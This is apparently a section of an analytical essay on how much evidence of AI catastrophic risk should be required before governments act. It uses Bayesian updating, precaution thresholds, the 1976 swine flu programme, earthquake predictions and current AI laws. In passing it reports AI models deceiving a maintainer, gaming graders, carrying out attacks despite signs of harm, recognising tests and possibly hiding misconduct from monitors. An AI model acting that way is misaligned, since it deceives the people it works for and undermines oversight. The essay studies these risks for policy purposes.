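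The objection that most limits the evidence is that misconduct is far from catastrophe. A model that tries to trick a software maintainer is a long way from one that kills large numbers of people or permanently takes control from them. For that to happen, misconduct would have to persist in much more capable systems, those systems would have to gain enough access to do great harm, and people would have to fail to stop them in time. In the four incidents that Anthropic studied in September, the models only tried to solve the exercise, and in some cases they tried to stop. Redwood Research has described ways score-seeking could lead to human disempowerment, but it calls its analysis speculative.

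AI also has nothing like the Gutenberg-Richter law, which relates the number of small earthquakes to the number of large ones. Researchers can't estimate a rate of catastrophes from a count of fake accounts or cheated tests unless they know how such incidents lead to catastrophes. Extrapolation is harder still because greater capability might help a model hide misconduct as well as understand what people want. Most of the evidence so far concerns the early steps toward catastrophe, and a person can accept all of it and still think the later steps very unlikely.

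### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose someone starts with a 1% credence that the risk is high. She then considers Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the July attack and the PyPI attack, and judges each of them three times as probable if the risk is high as if it is low. If the three are independent, she multiplies the ratios:

new odds = 3 × 3 × 3 × 1/99 = 27/99, or a credence of 21%

If the second and third only repeat what the first showed, they should add nothing:

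new odds = 3 × 1/99 = 3/99, or a credence of 3%

The general rule is to give each item the ratio it has once the earlier items are known:

combined ratio = ratio(E₁) × ratio(E₂, given E₁) × ratio(E₃, given E₁ and E₂)

If the second and third findings each still had a ratio of 1.5 after the first, the combined ratio would be 6.75 and the credence would be 6%. So the same three findings could justify a credence of 3%, 6% or 21%, depending on how much they overlap.

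These three pieces of evidence overlap a good deal. Mythos 5 carried out both attacks, and someone who already knew that it would reason past signs of real harm in one hacking test should not be very surprised that it did so in the other. The o3 experiment adds more because it used a different method and another company's model. But all three might have the same cause, which is that today's training makes models pursue success on a task at the expense of other things people care about.

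That possibility limits what such studies can show. Suppose this fact has a 90% chance of being true if the risk of catastrophe is high and a 30% chance if it is low. Proving it beyond doubt would give a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3. Even a hundred more experiments that bear on the risk only through this fact could not raise the credence above 3%. To raise it further, researchers would need evidence about the later steps, such as whether more capable models hide their misconduct and whether people can still stop them.

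Reassuring results can overlap too. The low attack rates of Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 come from one set of exercises, and the same developer made all three models. If the models behaved well because they recognised the test, all three rates are misleading for the same reason.

### AI beside Cascadia

The case for worrying about AI resembles the one Heaton and Kanamori made about Cascadia in 1984, before anyone had found traces of a great earthquake there. AI researchers also have a mechanism and some measurements, which describe how current models behave. Their comparisons are weaker, because other subduction zones are much more like Cascadia than any past invention or dominant species is like advanced AI.

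The growing grader gap is a little like the shortening of the land near Seattle. Both are real measurements that fit the dangerous explanation without ruling out the harmless one. Just as the rock might have been deforming permanently, score-seeking might remain a nuisance that developers find and correct in each new model.

The evidence on AI catastrophe includes nothing comparable to Atwater's buried marshes, which were hard to explain without a great earthquake. The July attack is evidence that a model can deceive people without being told to, but it isn't a small version of a catastrophe the way a magnitude 8 earthquake is a smaller version of a magnitude 9.

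AI researchers have a large advantage over the geologists in that they can run experiments on the hazard. Nobody could unlock the Cascadia fault to see whether the land stopped shortening, or run the winter of 1700 again with one thing changed. Højmark and colleagues could train two copies of a model that differed only in what they had learned about the grader. Järviniemi and colleagues could go back to the moment before an attack and rerun what followed hundreds of times. Researchers can also reduce the hazard while they study it. When Anthropic added more alignment training, biased reasoning fell on a test that the company had kept out of the training.

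The disadvantage is that the results go out of date. What an experiment finds about o3 may not hold for a model trained differently two years later, and nobody can experiment on a system that does not exist yet. By contrast, the fault that broke in 1700 is still there, so a marsh buried that winter remains evidence about the next earthquake.

To be about as strong as the evidence from the marshes, an observation would have to be improbable if the risk were low. An example would be a model that repeatedly did serious harm for a purpose nobody had given it and showed no sign of suspecting a test. In the four incidents it studied, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. That is mild evidence of lower risk, though a model that hid such goals well could have left much the same transcripts.

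## How much evidence should be required before acting

The strength of evidence needed before acting depends on the action's drawbacks and how much harm it would prevent. A 1% chance of disaster may justify moving a generator without justifying closing a power station. People can therefore agree on a minor precaution even if their estimates of the probability are very different. They can also share an estimate and still disagree about a major precaution because they weigh its drawbacks differently.

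### The threshold

Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent the whole loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the cost is C whether or not the disaster comes. The precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C, which means:

p > C/L

Most precautions are less reliable than that. If one prevents only a fraction e of the loss on average, the threshold rises to C/(eL).

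Suppose a sea wall for a nuclear plant costs $1 billion and would prevent a flood that does $100 billion of damage, about the sum the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO's former executives to pay. The wall is worth building if the chance of such a flood over the plant's remaining life is above 1%, or above 2% if the wall has only an even chance of holding. Suppose the owner could instead spend $20 million to raise the switchgear and backup generators, which would prevent a fifth of the loss, or $20 billion. That is worth doing if the chance of a flood is above 0.1%. If the chance is 1%, the wall at best breaks even, but raising the equipment is clearly worthwhile.

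A duty to report incidents prevents harm less directly than a halt to AI development. Suppose the duty costs AI developers $10 million a year and has a 1% chance of exposing a fault in time to stop a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The duty is worth having if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. Suppose a halt would cost $200 billion a year. Even if it were certain to prevent the disaster, it would be worth having only if the yearly chance were above 20%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% a year should support the reporting duty and oppose the halt.

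The formula treats a loss of $1 trillion as exactly a thousand times as bad as a loss of $1 billion, whereas people who buy insurance pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin. It also ignores who pays and who benefits. C has to include any new danger that the precaution creates, which is easy to forget.

### Big bang, low bar

As L grows, C/L shrinks, so the worse the disaster, the less probable it has to be before it deserves attention. The philosopher Huw Price, who used to help run a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, thought this principle needed a slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation". Price (2023) proposed "big bang, low bar", which is also the title of the piece. He was criticizing an editorial in *Nature* that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI was already doing. Price argued that *Nature*'s editors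 could not have had the expertise to dismiss the doomsday with the certainty that such a large risk requires, though he did not claim it was likely.

When one kind of mistake is worse than another, it is reasonable to require more evidence before risking the worse one. Price takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is so dangerous. A criminal court does the reverse, acquitting some guilty people because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price thinks those who want to set aside concerns about existential risk bear the heavier burden of proof, even when they are experts in the field.

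Price uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident for every 10 million flights, to suggest how low the bar for acting might be. He offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the whole species. If someone is 99% sure that an argument for AI's safety is sound, and thinks the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000 if it were not, the risk is at least 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit.

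Price's slogan sets a reasonable bar for investigating a risk, because investigation is cheap. As a condition for releasing a technology, the same bar would be close to a ban. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million trials without a disaster. Airlines reached their present safety record only after decades of learning from crashes. The slogan is about when to take a risk seriously, and the threshold for an expensive restriction can be far higher.

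### Pascal's mugging

A low bar for evidence can be exploited. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon demands your wallet and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people by magic if you refuse. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but whatever tiny probability you give the threat, the stranger can name enough victims to push C/L, the cost of paying divided by the loss threatened, below it. By the same reasoning, you would have to pay everyone who made such a threat.

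Price acknowledges the problem and gives two answers. One is that any practical response has to depend on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. The other is that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because worried researchers give probabilities that are "very far from tiny".

The second answer works only for someone who gives those probabilities some weight. Narayanan and Kapoor consider them guesses, and in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they warn that such reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an eternity in hell justifies believing in God. Some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent every future life, which lowers the threshold for acting to almost nothing. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today raises the threshold, but a 1% risk of extinction still amounts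 to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk to 800,000. Even the lower figure would justify a good deal of spending if anyone could trust it.

Another reply, which doesn't depend on who is trustworthy, is that an enormous loss may be possible whichever way one decides. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If a restriction might either prevent an extinction or cause one, the same loss L is on both sides, and the decision depends on which outcome is more probable. A larger L makes the right choice matter more, but it doesn't favor the restriction.

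### How common false alarms are

Warnings that came true are easy to remember, which biases the lessons people draw from them. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner looked for warnings that had proved false. They collected 88 examples that critics had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted and later evidence had shown with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

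Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that had been cited as false positives, in which regulators supposedly acted against a risk that turned out not to exist. Only four were genuine false positives. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Some of the rest had never been regulated. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are rare compared with missed warnings and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

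The review is good evidence that many famous "false alarms" were not false, but it does not measure how often alarms are false. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) objected that the review's criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as if they were true values. If half of the roughly 30 unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, the count of false alarms would rise from four to about 19. The sample also came from critics' complaints, so it can't show what share of all precautionary rules were unnecessary.

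A government that acts whenever the probability of a disaster exceeds 5% should expect many false alarms. If the disasters it acts against have an average probability of 10%, about nine in ten would not have happened even without action, though each decision to act could still have been right.

In one of the four confirmed cases, the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animal studies seemed to show harm from irradiated food. It gave no new approvals until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers. The delay allowed whatever food poisoning irradiation would have prevented, and nobody who fell ill could have known that a regulator's caution was to blame.

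### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed tens of millions. Scientists on the government's immunisation committee knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. Some also believed that pandemics came every 11 years, because they had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, but those dates give only two intervals. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole American population.

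The vaccination programme was a defensible bet by the threshold. It had a budget of $137 million, and the 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine prevented the whole loss, the programme was worth its cost as long as the probability of a similar pandemic was above 3.5%. If it prevented half, the threshold was 7%.

The pandemic never came. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks before the government stopped the programme in December. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, had appeared in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. Hansen and Tickner put direct spending at about $125 million, and lawsuits probably cost another $100 million. If Ford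 had known the full cost, the two thresholds would have been about 6% and 12%, not counting the harm the vaccine did to people.

David Sencer ran the federal Center for Disease Control in 1976 and lost his job over the swine flu vaccination program. Thirty years later, he still held that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, but he and Millar conceded that the decision to start vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak alone deserves serious debate.

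The most useful criticism of the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme is that CDC director David Sencer combined two decisions, whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject people with it (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978, *Reflections*). The first was urgent because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, but the second could have waited. At the committee's March meeting, one member suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer could have tied the start of mass vaccination to an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

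The serious drawback of stockpiling was that the vaccine might reach people too late. In 1957 the epidemic arrived early, when people had received only about a quarter of the doses, and officials feared a repeat. Some state health officials later claimed that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. Nobody settled whether this was possible at the time because the committee never properly discussed it.

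Officials also refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, describing it as a strong possibility of unknown probability. This made it hard for them to change their minds. Suppose they had started at 20% and thought a coming pandemic would have a 50% chance of producing more cases somewhere by September. When no cases appeared, they would have lowered their estimate to 11% under Bayes' rule. That might have been reason enough to keep the vaccine in storage. Instead, at each review they found that a pandemic remained possible, and they continued the programme.

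One adviser, Reuel Stallones, explained the committee's logic to Neustadt and Fineberg with a table of four outcomes. In the table, public health suffers avoidable harm only if a pandemic comes and there is no programme. This reasoning always favours acting, however improbable the pandemic, because it leaves out any harm from the programme itself, such as the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome later linked to the vaccine.

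Stoto (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle and Emerging Biological Risks*, sees this case as part of a wider tendency for health officials to take either the strongest measure or none, when they could choose an intermediate one and adjust it. One counterexample comes from the 1970s, when American regulators learned that nitrites, which protect cured meat from botulism, could form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. According to Hansen and Tickner, they required producers to use less nitrite and to include an additive that blocks the harmful reaction, instead of banning nitrites. The amount of nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell by four-fifths, with no loss of protection against botulism.

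### The earthquake that was due on 3 December

In February 1988 Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, told a seminar in Atlanta that a damaging earthquake could strike near Memphis in early December 1990. He later gave even odds of a magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, within about two days of 3 December, because the pull of the Moon and Sun would be unusually strong. Seismologists put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any given two days at about 1 in 60,000. Even allowing for the wider range of dates and magnitudes, Browning's figure was thousands of times higher than theirs.

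*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) describes how people responded to a predicted earthquake that did not happen. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million on earthquake insurance. Schools closed in several states, and up to 40,000 pupils in Missouri alone missed classes on the predicted day. More than 30 television and radio trucks came to New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people, to cover the expected earthquake.

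Browning's theory was easy to check. The tidal pull expected on 3 December was only 0.6% stronger than a peak in December 1982 and slightly weaker than one in December 1964, and no significant earthquake had occurred on either date. But a federal panel of earthquake experts at first declined to evaluate the prediction because they thought it scientifically insignificant, and they published their rebuttal only six weeks before the date. By then reporters had turned to David Stewart, the director of a university earthquake centre, who told them that Browning's record could not be ignored. Many of the agencies that sent out safety leaflets didn't say whether the prediction was sound, and many people took their silence as support.

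New Madrid faced a real hazard. Three great earthquakes struck the area in the winter of 1811–12, and studies around 1990 gave about a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within 15 to 30 years. That was a good reason to strengthen buildings and buy insurance, which protect people whenever an earthquake comes. Closing schools on one particular Monday made sense only if Browning had known the date.

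### How Cascadia and Jogan differed

Browning had never published his method in detail, nobody had replicated his results, and Spence and colleagues found no support for his claimed successes. By contrast, Atwater published his evidence from Cascadia, showed it to colleagues in the field and proposed tests that could have refuted his explanation. Anyone could also check the evidence from Okamura's team by coring the sand layers again.

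The 1976 swine flu alarm is harder to separate from them, because competent scientists raised it and the virus was real. They went wrong in inferring a pandemic from one outbreak, using theories about cycles based on a handful of cases. Later evidence also weakened the case for a pandemic, but the plan stayed the same. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom had only minor symptoms, and no further outbreak appeared. At Cascadia, by contrast, new findings kept strengthening the case for great earthquakes. An alarm deserves more weight if it survives tests that could have refuted it.

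The cases also differed in how long people could safely wait before acting. Officials could have waited the few months it took to learn whether swine flu would spread. TEPCO could not have waited to see whether a tsunami would reach Fukushima, but it could have started with the cheaper protective work while it studied the rest.

### Japan's turn to the worst case

According to Okamura, Japan's national and local governments were reluctant before 2011 to plan for a large earthquake without firm evidence that one had happened. After the 2011 disaster, they decided to plan for the worst possible earthquake and tsunami, whether or not anything like it was on record. Okamura says that what people asked of researchers turned almost 180 degrees.

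Okamura worries that the new policy could overstate the danger. Earth scientists cannot yet determine the largest earthquake a fault can produce, so officials who ask for the worst case may get one that is needlessly large. He adds that news media prefer reports of bigger tsunamis, and that people will stop trusting earthquake research if such reports prove wrong.

Planning for the worst case ignores how likely it is. That does little harm if the response is cheap. An evacuation map can assume a 20-metre wave for about the same price as a 10-metre one, although people may tire of drills for a flood that never comes. But each extra metre of sea wall costs money that could protect people from something more likely. In 2011 Japan's Central Disaster Management Council accordingly recommended building sea walls for the tsunamis that come every several decades to a hundred-odd years, and relying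 mainly on evacuation for the largest.

### The evidence dilemma

AI policymakers face the same problem with less evidence and a hazard that changes faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, harm may occur first.

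The threshold formula can be extended to show when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a hazard has a 40% chance of being real, in which case it will do $100 billion of damage unless the government spends $20 billion to prevent it. Acting now costs $20 billion. Alternatively, the government could wait for a study that will settle the question, and act only if the hazard is real. Let q be the chance that a real hazard does its damage before the study is finished. The expected cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is:

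0.4 × [100q + 20(1 − q)] = 8 + 32q

That is less than 20 if q is below 0.375. So even with a 40% chance of disaster, twice the ordinary threshold, waiting is better if the evidence is likely to arrive in time. This holds only if somebody is carrying out the study, because otherwise waiting just postpones the same decision.

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, faced this question in September 2024, when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to follow a safety protocol, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, though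 smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Newsom's point about size was a reasonable criticism of the bill. His appeal to empirical analysis is harder to assess, because he did not say what findings would have been enough. Developers also held much of the relevant evidence, and the bill would have given the state some of it through audits and incident reports.

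Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a general version of this argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. Hansen and Tickner report that some industries have recruited reputable scientists to cast doubt on evidence of harm. This history is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, though it doesn't show that people who want better evidence about AI are insincere or wrong. The paper's stronger argument is that AI regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks.

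### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions on principle as well as on cost. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike a company, which may act on a forecaster's hunch, a government that uses force has to explain itself to the people it restrains. This matters most when a restriction affects some people more than others. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would mainly harm the people and companies who rely on such models. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of evidence on whoever proposes the restriction.

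Price puts the burden of proof on the other side, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Price asks when a risk deserves serious attention, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask when the state may coerce people. One can require little evidence for studying AI catastrophe and much more for banning a model. They disagree over measures in between, such as compulsory testing before release, which restrict developers somewhat and might prevent a great deal of harm.

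Public justification can't require everyone to agree on the probability. Governments make builders follow earthquake codes even though experts dispute how often the ground will shake, and a builder who rejects the estimate still has to comply. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that seismologists have faults to measure and past earthquakes to count. That difference supports requiring more evidence for AI restrictions than for building codes, but it doesn't support waiting to restrict AI until the evidence is equally good, since that may never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader who commented on their essay objected that such policies should arguably help if the risk is high as well.

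### The standards in current rules and proposals

American lawmakers have so far required little evidence before mandating disclosure, and they are still arguing about how much to require before stopping a model. Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year after the veto. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares it with similar laws in New York and Illinois, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers three proposals before Congress, none of which is law. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) covers a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

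| Law or proposal | What it requires or allows | What someone has to show first |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Nothing about the danger of a particular model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing about the danger of a particular model |
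| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Similar duties, with independent audits every year from 2028 | Nothing about the danger of a particular model |
| FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act (proposed) | A federal regulator could block a dangerous model | That the model is dangerous, to the government's satisfaction |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | The same power, and approval before an advanced model's release | The developer has to obtain approval |
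| Anthropic's draft bill | The government could block a model through the courts | An imminent catastrophic risk, to a court's satisfaction |

The state laws fit the threshold well. The duties they impose are a small burden compared with the losses at stake, so a small probability of catastrophe is enough to justify them, and they would also be useful against lesser harms. They also produce evidence, because a regulator who receives incident reports from every large developer can see whether serious misconduct is becoming more common. Outsiders cannot tell this from the companies' announcements. But a developer can report only the incidents it notices, and Anthropic took months to find one of its own. Independent audits may help if the auditors have enough access to look for incidents themselves.

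Blocking a model is far more coercive, so it is reasonable to require more evidence for it. A court hearing would let the developer contest weak evidence and protect it from an official acting out of panic or for political reasons. Even so, the standard in Anthropic's draft is high, though how high depends on how judges would interpret it. If "catastrophic risk" meant that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the government would lose almost every case worth bringing. Suppose delaying a release would cost $5 billion and prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. The delay would be worthwhile if the probability of the disaster were above 0.5%, a hundredth of what such a court would require. If judges instead required convincing proof of a 5% risk, the standard would be much easier to meet.

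The word "imminent" might be the greater obstacle. People could release a model, copy it and build it into other systems months before it did serious harm, and by then a court order might achieve little. The government could also struggle to show that harm was imminent when nothing like it had happened before. The Tokyo High Court set a similarly demanding standard for TEPCO's executives when it looked for evidence strong enough to justify shutting the plant.

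Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that clause was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. If such a clause removed state reporting requirements without replacing them, the government would have to meet a higher standard of proof with less evidence.

An approval system like the one in the MONITOR Act has the opposite weakness. If the developer has to show that a model is safe, and nobody knows how to show this for a system with new abilities, the regulator must either refuse every application or approve models on weak evidence. A refusal could also delay medical or scientific uses, and the people harmed by the delay would be as hard to identify as those who fell ill while irradiated food was off the market.

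Lawmakers could avoid choosing a single standard by borrowing the trigger that Neustadt and Fineberg proposed for swine flu. A law might require reports and audits now, but approval before release only after auditors find, for example, that a developer's models repeatedly hide serious misconduct from its monitors. It could also specify what results would end the approval requirement. Lawmakers would have to agree in advance on what the auditors should look for, and a model that recognised the test might avoid triggering the requirement.
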